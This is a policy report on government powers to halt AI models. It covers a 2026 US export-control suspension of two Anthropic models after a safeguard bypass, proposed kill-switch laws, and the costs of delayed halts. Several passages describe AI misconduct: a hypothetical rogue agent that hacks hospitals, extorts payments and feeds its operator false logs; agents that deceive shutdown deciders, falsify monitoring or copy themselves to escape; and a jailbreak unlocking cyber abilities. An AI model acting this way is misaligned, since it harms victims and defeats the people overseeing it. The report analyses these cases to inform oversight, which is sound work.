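A senior White House official gave POLITICO a different account, saying the administration spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. The two accounts are partly compatible, since officials may have set a deadline at 1 p.m., let it pass, and kept talking until the letter was ready. They still differ on whether officials were making a request or giving an order, which matters to a company deciding whether it may negotiate.

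The models went offline about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call and more than a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. That is quick for a decision involving several departments, but it would have been too slow for the freight company, whose agent could have damaged the payments database before officials finished their first meeting.

### How a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation required for an ordinary rule. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

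The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick nevertheless required a licence for foreign nationals from every country. For those inside the United States, he relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

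The halt widened at each step. Amazon had reported a problem with Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. He barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. Suppose the freight company is in Ohio, employs only US citizens and runs its invoice agent on Fable 5. It would have lost the model that night, even though Lutnick hadn't barred anyone there from using it.

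A narrower order could have restricted what the model did instead of who used it. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Commerce could have asked Anthropic to send all security work there until it had fixed the weakness. This would have contained the problem without halting the model. Neither side's public account mentions such an offer. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it also stopped allies from using the models for cyber defence. Rozenshtein points out that restricting foreign employees could also lock out researchers needed for the repair.

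It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The user receives answers but not the model's weights or source code. BIS had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce could argue that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. But BIS had not previously treated the mere possibility of access to a technology as a release of it. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an answer is itself controlled technology if someone needs it to develop or use a restricted item, such as software for cyberattacks.

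Before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but thought a ban on all foreign access would need more justification. After the letter came out, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it, but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Ordinary litigation is too slow to protect a company that loses a model on a Friday night, so appeals against emergency halts need to be decided within days.

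### What the bypass showed

The administration argued that a trusted company had got past the safeguards on an unusually dangerous model and that Anthropic wouldn't act. Officials had the National Security Agency check Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to POLITICO. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Officials were baffled by the refusal because Amodei had compared the dangers of this technology to those of a nuclear bomb. One person familiar with the government's thinking said a prompt fix or pause would have prevented the order.

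Anthropic answered that it had received only verbal evidence, that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that it had never refused to fix anything. It examined a report that it believed was behind the order, and on 12 June it described the findings as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had left this out of its first statement, but the omission mattered less because every model it tested could write the same demonstration. In those tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 also found the same flaws.

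The two sides were addressing partly different concerns, with Anthropic focusing on what Amazon had obtained and officials worrying about what else the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level Mythos had set. Anthropic's comparison answers the first concern strongly but the second less so, because a method that first yields something harmless might later yield something worse.

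Testing the same method on more dangerous tasks would help settle this. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not entirely independent. On the public evidence, Anthropic still has the better case, mainly because it published results that others can check and the government didn't.

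Officials may have had other reasons for the order. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same bypass, but the basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it. A few weeks earlier, officials had objected to Anthropic giving a foreign telecommunications company access to Mythos. The White House says it threatened export controls at the time, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios (*They screwed us*) that the company revoked access without any such threat. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release.

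### Testing and approval before the release

In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. An administration official complained to Axios that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

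Sources close to Anthropic differ on how far the government had agreed to the release. One said officials did not object after several notices, but Anthropic claims it had explicit approval. The Irish Times also reports that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved the model. According to Fox Business, officials had made it clear that the release would be the first test of a 2 June presidential order on voluntary safety testing. That order gave the government no way to stop a release, so it's hard to say what approval would have meant. Commerce could reasonably change its mind when new evidence arrived, but Anthropic had told everyone to expect a narrow jailbreak.

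The government was also not neutral, since it was still fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply chain risk label. Sacks insisted this dispute had nothing to do with the order, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly linked the two and celebrated. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that a judge found signs of illegal retaliation in the Pentagon dispute in March, although an appeals court sided with the military in April. An outside decision-maker with no revenue at stake may still have a reason to want a particular company's model switched off.

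### What customers lost

About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg that many were using it to find flaws and test their defences before attackers got similar tools (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). She thought the halt would leave them less time to prepare. More than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

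Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. The claim deserves some caution, because Legion had used the model for only three days and the claim supported its lawsuit. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which stayed available, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check first whether their own policies and promises to clients required a review. It also warned about software that adopts the newest model automatically, because a company might not know it depended on Fable 5 until the service stopped.

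Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the 18-day halt fell between a short outage, which usually earns customers a credit, and a long absence, which may let them cancel. The law firm represented Legion, so it was not neutral, but it sensibly advises that contracts specify what happens when a government withdraws the model.

The order made some politicians abroad reconsider relying on American AI. A British member of parliament said that UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points to a US presidential memorandum from a week earlier, which sought to prevent companies from disabling AI systems that US forces depend on. The US government then made Anthropic cut off models that allied governments were using for their own security.

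The order may also affect what companies tell the government. A cyber lawyer asked Bloomberg why a developer would volunteer for government testing if the results could lead to such a drastic response. But OpenAI became more accommodating, at least for a while. Later in June, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request.

### Eighteen days to restoration

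On Monday 15 June, Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, led a delegation to the Commerce Department. Officials would not lift the controls until the weakness was fixed to their satisfaction. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, the officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The talks had stalled by Tuesday.

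Lutnick approved the return in two stages. The first left Fable 5 offline (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users before 12 June | The public worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| Barred by the order | Foreign nationals | Foreign nationals |
| Cut off by Anthropic | Everyone | Everyone |
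| Allowed back on 26 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations and their foreign staff, and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| After the controls ended on 30 June | The public worldwide, from 1 July | The approved organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were known. That was a sensible way to restore part of the service. If the government had used a similar list of trusted organisations on 12 June, many security teams might never have lost access to the model.

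The government lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's promise to look for and address security risks, work with it on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often, and some users complained after the model's return that it had become more restrictive, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

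The later accounts do little to support the original decision. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own experts thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had considered too weak to leave in service. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, because the law did not require it.

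Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun drafting a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The rating would depend on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Such a scale would have given Amodei and the officials something specific to argue about on 12 June, though the companies drafting it would also be subject to it.

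On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). His letter of 30 June settled the matter for these two models only. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, but set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal.

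## Proposed government powers to shut down AI systems

In June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary had to read an export rule broadly to take two Claude models out of service, because Congress had never passed a law for that purpose. Members of Congress and the governor of California have since proposed several such laws. Journalists tend to call all of these proposals kill switches, although a kill switch is only the technical means of quickly stopping or restricting an AI system. The proposals differ mainly in who may order the use of a kill switch, what evidence is required, and how soon a court can intervene.

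### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The draft is stamped 13 July, so work on it began before the break-in became public. By August, Lieu was citing unauthorised hacks of other companies as a reason to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

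The bill would first require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single suspicious account, or shut the model down completely. The requirement would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, working through the cybersecurity agency CISA, could then order such a company to use the switch. The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had already occurred. Covered incidents would include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or killing at least ten people or doing at least $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. They would also include any "loss-of-control scenario",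 in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

That last category is so broad that the freight company's agent might fall into it just by using the accountant's password, if officials decided that a payments database was a high-stakes setting. But the bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face break-in counted, as they could under California's reporting law.

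Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance by audit or inspection, and a company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The act sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restoring the model.

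### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day with four co-sponsors. In the July text, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The secretary could act before anyone was hurt, but the freight case would fall far short of the definition.

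An order could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, including the kind of internal testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It could also apply only to particular users or purposes (such as Fable 5's security work in June), or only while certain safeguards are missing.

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary issue orders in two stages. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require a written finding of fact and would last 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. The secretary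 would have 14 days to answer any application to lift an order. These terms for restoring a model are much better than those Anthropic got in June.

The provisions on court review are weaker. A developer could request a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. But no court could suspend a provisional order unless the developer claimed a constitutional violation. The June halt lasted 18 days, so under this procedure it could have ended before any judge considered a non-constitutional objection.

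To prevent a repeat of June, Obernolte and Trahan's bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk by any route other than the one it sets out. This limit is useful, but an official could try to avoid it by citing a different reason, such as use by a foreign military.

Another weakness is the definition of a frontier model, which includes only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Officials could raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, the emergency power would not cover them.

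### Other proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that a revised version in November would add an Office of AI Security and penalties for near misses. The same post reports that three other representatives released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, with emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also count Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Kean among the kill switch proposals. None of these is law. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will have to be reintroduced.

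### California's second attempt

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill containing a kill switch. He revived the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asked a panel of experts to consider a kill switch but did not itself require one (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

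California published its recommendations two months later. They would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement does not specify what counts as an emergency or which official would decide. It also proposes a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

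The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This condition is sensible because it lets the people who know the system try first, but an official still has to decide when a delay amounts to a refusal. The White House and Anthropic disagreed over this in June. A written deadline would settle most such disputes.

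The panel would also require developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and cut California's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". A proposed ballot initiative would instead let a state commission issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office.

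The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. That ban doesn't cover shutdown orders, so California might keep its shutdown power but lose the 48-hour reporting deadline that would help officials know when to use it. The November revision may be more favorable to California because it reportedly includes a federal floor for state AI laws.

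### What the European Union can already do

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. Before making either request, it may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding.

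This procedure suits a danger that builds over weeks, because a provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although the Commission can shorten that period in an urgent case. The power to restrict or withdraw covers models on the EU market, so it fits a product like Fable 5 better than a research model being tested. It also doesn't apply outside the EU, so a freight company in Ohio could keep using a model after the Commission had it withdrawn in Europe.

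| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | California recommendations | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Necessary and appropriate; serious, substantiated concern for risk-reduction measures |
| Official in charge | Secretary of Homeland Security | Commerce Secretary | The state; office left open in the announcement | European Commission |
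| Range of orders | From suspending one account to full shutdown | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use, wholly or partly | Immediate shutdown | Restrict, withdraw or recall |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None in the announcement | None |
| Court review | Appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | District court, for final orders only; constitutional claims at any time | None in the announcement | EU courts can review binding decisions and fines |
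| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in July, not law | In committee, with a November revision | No bill yet | In force; the Commission could enforce it from 2 August |

### Choosing a switch and finding its owner

A legal order only helps if it reaches someone who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches*, a CSET guide for policymakers (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), describes mechanisms at several levels. Software mechanisms let a provider restrict a customer's access to the model or block a harness, the program that lets a model use tools. Network mechanisms block one internet address or cut the connections between many. Physical mechanisms disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre.

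Each level includes both narrow and broad options. Disconnecting a chip may affect one customer, whereas withdrawing a popular model through software may affect millions. A law that ranked the levels from mild to severe would therefore misjudge how disruptive some shutdowns are.

Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a mechanism its "intervention owner" and point out that this may not be the company that developed the technology. Before issuing an order, an official has to find out where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Outside business hours, finding the right telephone number could be the slowest part. Regulators could collect emergency contacts from developers and cloud providers now, without a new law.

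### An agent on someone else's servers

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes a hypothetical case in which a model's developer cannot shut down an agent built on it. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model for private use and fine-tunes it into an agent for commercial cyber operations. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's own monitoring doesn't reveal the attacks.

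Suppose the firm in the original example rents servers from a cloud provider instead of leasing space in a shared data centre. A hospital notices the intrusion and traces the traffic to one of the provider's addresses. The provider matches the address to a customer that has always paid its bills. The provider's least disruptive option is to suspend that customer's account, which stops the agent without affecting anyone else on the same machines. It can confirm within minutes that nothing is still running there. But the agent has created credentials, so the victims also have to cancel those and watch for logins from elsewhere.

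An order under the Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't stop the agent. The firm probably earns too little from the technology to be covered (less than $500 million), and the provider isn't covered because it rents out servers without selling the model. The developer is covered, but it can't reach the agent. Homeland Security could change the Act's definitions only by making a rule, which would take too long during an incident.

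Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would apply to fine-tuned versions of a model and would bind anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with the developer. A cloud provider could still object that it was only renting servers to a customer and had no dealings with the developer. Congress could avoid this argument by letting the official who issues an order address it to whoever controls the machines.

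The provider might suspend the account without an order. Cloud contracts commonly allow suspension for abuse, and most providers would not want to keep serving an agent that was robbing hospitals. An official who called with good evidence could get the account suspended that night, so the legal power would matter only if the provider refused.

### Why cutting the electricity might not work

If no company could or would stop the agent, officials might try to cut its power supply. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do this swiftly within the law. They treat it as the last of six steps:

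- The developer and the deploying firm monitor the agent, which may conceal what it is doing.
- They or the cloud provider disconnect it and revoke its credentials, but it may hold others that nobody knows about.
- The developer shuts down the model, although copies may be running elsewhere.
- The data centre's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time.
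- Officials make network companies disconnect the facility, but they have to find every connection, and their legal powers are untested or badly suited to the job.
- A utility cuts the grid supply, and backup power may keep the machines running.

A capable agent could cause several of these failures at once. For example, it might persuade or deceive the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or falsify the monitoring data so that nobody thinks one is necessary.

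To cut the electricity, officials first have to find the building. This could be difficult because running a model takes far less computing than training one, so an agent could be running in many places that are smaller and less visible than the data centre where it was trained. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. An agent that could copy itself to another site quickly enough would also escape the shutdown. Officials would face unsettled legal and institutional questions as well.

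The evidence on backup power is convincing, because data centres install it to survive power cuts. The legal conclusion is more limited, because Colgan and colleagues are considering a moderately dangerous system and accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. For the moderate case, they think a court order is the realistic way to shut the system down, and cutting grid power is a weak fallback.

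They also criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism is only partly fair to Lieu and Moran, whose bill would require companies to maintain a working switch and let officials inspect it. But the bill puts those duties on companies that offer models to others, not on landlords, network companies or utilities.

### Whether officials should have this power

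The best argument for letting the government shut down AI systems is that AI incidents can harm people who have no contract with the developer and no means of stopping its systems, as happened to Hugging Face. The developer also has a financial interest in keeping them running. Newsom compared leaving regulation to the companies with "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attacks its agents carried out. A lawsuit may compensate victims and make companies more careful, but it is too slow to stop an agent that is still running.

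Opponents can answer that in July OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing and did not refuse to stop them. Officials would have known even less, so a shutdown power would probably have made no difference that week. The public record contains few clear cases of a company that understood a serious danger and still refused to act, and the nearest one, Anthropic's in June, is still disputed. A public shutdown power would therefore mostly guard against a kind of refusal that hasn't clearly happened yet, which makes the harm from using it wrongly especially important.

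Officials are more likely to make mistakes when they have little information. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed outside auditors to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That would help with a danger that an audit can uncover, but not with a break-in that ends within hours. Auditors may also hesitate to upset the companies they depend on. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. California's panel suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, which would remove some of that pressure.

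Political misuse is a more serious worry. The Pentagon applied its supply chain risk label after Anthropic reportedly refused to accept modified safety configurations, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. An administration in such a dispute might be tempted to shut down the company's main product. The FRONTIER Act would give the final decision to the same office that signed the June letter, even if the department's head of AI security disagreed.

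But rejecting these bills wouldn't remove that temptation. Officials acted without them in June, using a power with no expiry date and no hearing. A law with time limits, written reasons and conditions for lifting an order would give companies more protection than they have now. That is a good argument for the FRONTIER Act, particularly if Congress let a judge review provisional orders within a few days. It is a weaker argument for the Kill Switch Act, under which an order could last indefinitely.

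Critics also object that the triggers are vague. In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it is justified. The objection about who decides doesn't apply to the two July bills, since each gives the decision to a particular cabinet secretary. The objection about scope is partly right, because an order could cover anything from one account to a whole model. The objection about justification is the hardest to answer, and Bureau of AI similarly notes that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" require judgement rather than measurement.

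Supporters can reply that a precise list would miss new kinds of failure, as OpenAI's own incident categories did in July. Congress could meet both concerns by requiring stronger evidence for broader orders. An official could suspend one account for two days on fairly weak evidence, but would need much stronger evidence to withdraw a model from everyone. Lieu and Moran require a "proportionate" response but leave the secretary to judge what that means.

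Under the Kill Switch Act, a hospital that relied on a model might learn of a shutdown order only after losing access. Regulators would have to consider damage to critical infrastructure when writing the rules for companies' kill switches, but the bill doesn't expressly require the secretary to consider it again before issuing an order. The regulators would also have to consider measures such as moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An emergency order could require such a move for a short list of essential customers.

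## What delay and false alarms cost each decision-maker

An emergency order to halt an AI model disrupts a hospital that uses it, even though the hospital did not choose the halt. If nobody halts a dangerous model, its victims suffer from the delay. The person who decides may be little affected by either outcome, so two sensible people in different jobs could stop the same system at very different times.

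### A threshold for halting

Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, h the hourly harm that a halt would prevent if it is, and c the hourly cost of halting. An hour of waiting causes p × h of harm on average, while an hour's halt costs c whether or not the alarm is real. Responders should therefore halt when:

p × h > c

Decision-makers should halt once the probability that the alarm is real (p) exceeds the hourly cost of a halt (c) divided by the hourly harm it would prevent (h). In a hypothetical case where a halt costs $1 million an hour and would prevent $20 million of harm an hour, the threshold is 5%. A responder who sees a 10% chance that the alarm is real should therefore halt, even though nine in ten such alarms would be false.

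Now suppose she bears the full cost of the halt but only a tenth of the harm, because the rest falls on strangers. For her, h is $2 million and the threshold rises to 50%. If she bore less than a twentieth of the harm, she would gain by leaving the system running even when she was certain the alarm was real. If she bore a tenth of both the harm and the cost, her threshold would return to 5%, so the distortion comes from the imbalance between her two shares.

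The invented cost is the right order of magnitude for a large developer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.286 billion, which is about $3.7 million an hour across all its products. Withdrawing one model would put only part of that at risk, though customers would have their own losses. There is no comparable figure for h.

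Containment has a much lower threshold because it costs much less. If pausing the freight company's agent costs $1,000 an hour and the agent could do $200,000 of damage in that time, the engineer should pause it whenever the probability of that damage is above 0.5%.

### Where the rule needs adjusting

Nobody knows p or h precisely during an incident, and h can differ greatly from the harm in a typical case. Suppose the harm would be $1 million an hour in nine cases out of ten and $191 million in the tenth. The average is still $20 million, but a responder who pictures an ordinary case would compare $1 million with $1 million and wait until she was certain.

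Restarting also costs money, say $2 million, however short the halt. If staff can determine whether the alarm is real in one hour, a halt costs $3 million in total and prevents up to $20 million of harm, so the threshold is 15%. If they need four hours, the halt costs $6 million and prevents up to $80 million of harm, so the threshold falls to 7.5%. Halting is therefore easier to justify when an alarm takes longer to check.

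A halt can also endanger people who depend on the service, and c should include that harm. If hospitals would suffer $4 million of harm an hour without the model, the original threshold rises from 5% to 25%, which is a good reason to arrange backups in advance.

The rule works least well for irreversible harm, such as the theft of medical records or a patient's death. The risk of such harm usually justifies halting before the calculated threshold is reached, unless the halt itself could kill someone.

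### Who pays for a wrong decision

The table gives a rough guess at how the costs fall. The evidence behind it is uneven, and individuals will differ.

| Who decides | Cost to them of an unnecessary halt | Cost to them of a late halt | Likely bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | Annoyed colleagues, perhaps a worse review | Blame, if anyone traces the delay to her | To wait, unless managers protect her |
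| Safety staff | Credibility with product teams, perhaps their jobs | Failure at their main task | To halt early |
| Executives | Sales, customers and ground lost to rivals | Lawsuits and damaged reputations | To wait |
| Board | Angry shareholders | Legal exposure and public criticism | To follow the executives |
| Cloud provider | Fees from a customer | Little, unless its own systems suffer | To wait if the customer is large |
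| Government | Complaints from companies and users | Blame for a visible disaster | Depends on the politics |

An engineer bears almost none of the lost revenue or public harm, so her threshold for raising an alarm depends mostly on how colleagues will react. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) describes the same problem in a factory. When a worker signals a fault, a lamp lights up with her station's number and a supervisor walks over. If she says nothing, the defect turns up later, somewhere else, and isn't attributed to anyone.

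Safety staff have the opposite bias, but they also have careers to think about. TNW reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company folded safety back into research. Jan Leike, who ran an earlier safety team there and quit in 2024, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. Neither departure is evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for urging a halt. Whatever the reason, the dismissals of three safety researchers that October probably made their colleagues more cautious.

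Competition is probably the main pressure on executives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing for its stock market listing as a statement that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. In the filing, Anthropic also warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also tells investors in the filing that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

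Anthropic could afford the lost sales from halting a dangerous model. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. Losing all its revenue for 18 days, the length of the June halt, would cost about $1.6 billion at the rate it earned in the first half of the year, or little more than 1% of its cash. A halt might do more damage by sending customers to a competitor or by unsettling investors just before a listing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to list next year, which would give it the same worry. Executives sometimes accept these costs, as OpenAI's did when they paused training twice in 2026.

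A board can overrule executives, but the people who choose its directors can oppose it. At Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust. They might do so if the trust pressed for a long, unpopular halt.

Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, much of it presumably with cloud companies. A provider would hesitate to cut off a customer that large, whereas suspending a small firm's account costs it almost nothing.

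Governments lose no sales when a model goes offline, which could make them too quick to halt one. In June 2026 the US defence secretary celebrated the order against Anthropic, which suggests that a halt can also bring political rewards. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend on AI companies for their operations and sometimes for investments and taxes, which could also make them too slow. Their banking example of a slow official body is Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

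### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A company can be slow to stop even when it bears nearly all the harm itself. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software fault. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

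In the days before, a technician had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers and missed the last, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened, the old code began placing trades for customers without checking whether it had already filled their orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

Knight's staff had two early chances to notice the fault. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 automated e-mails about it, but nobody had designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and the software could not stop trading when the account exceeded it.

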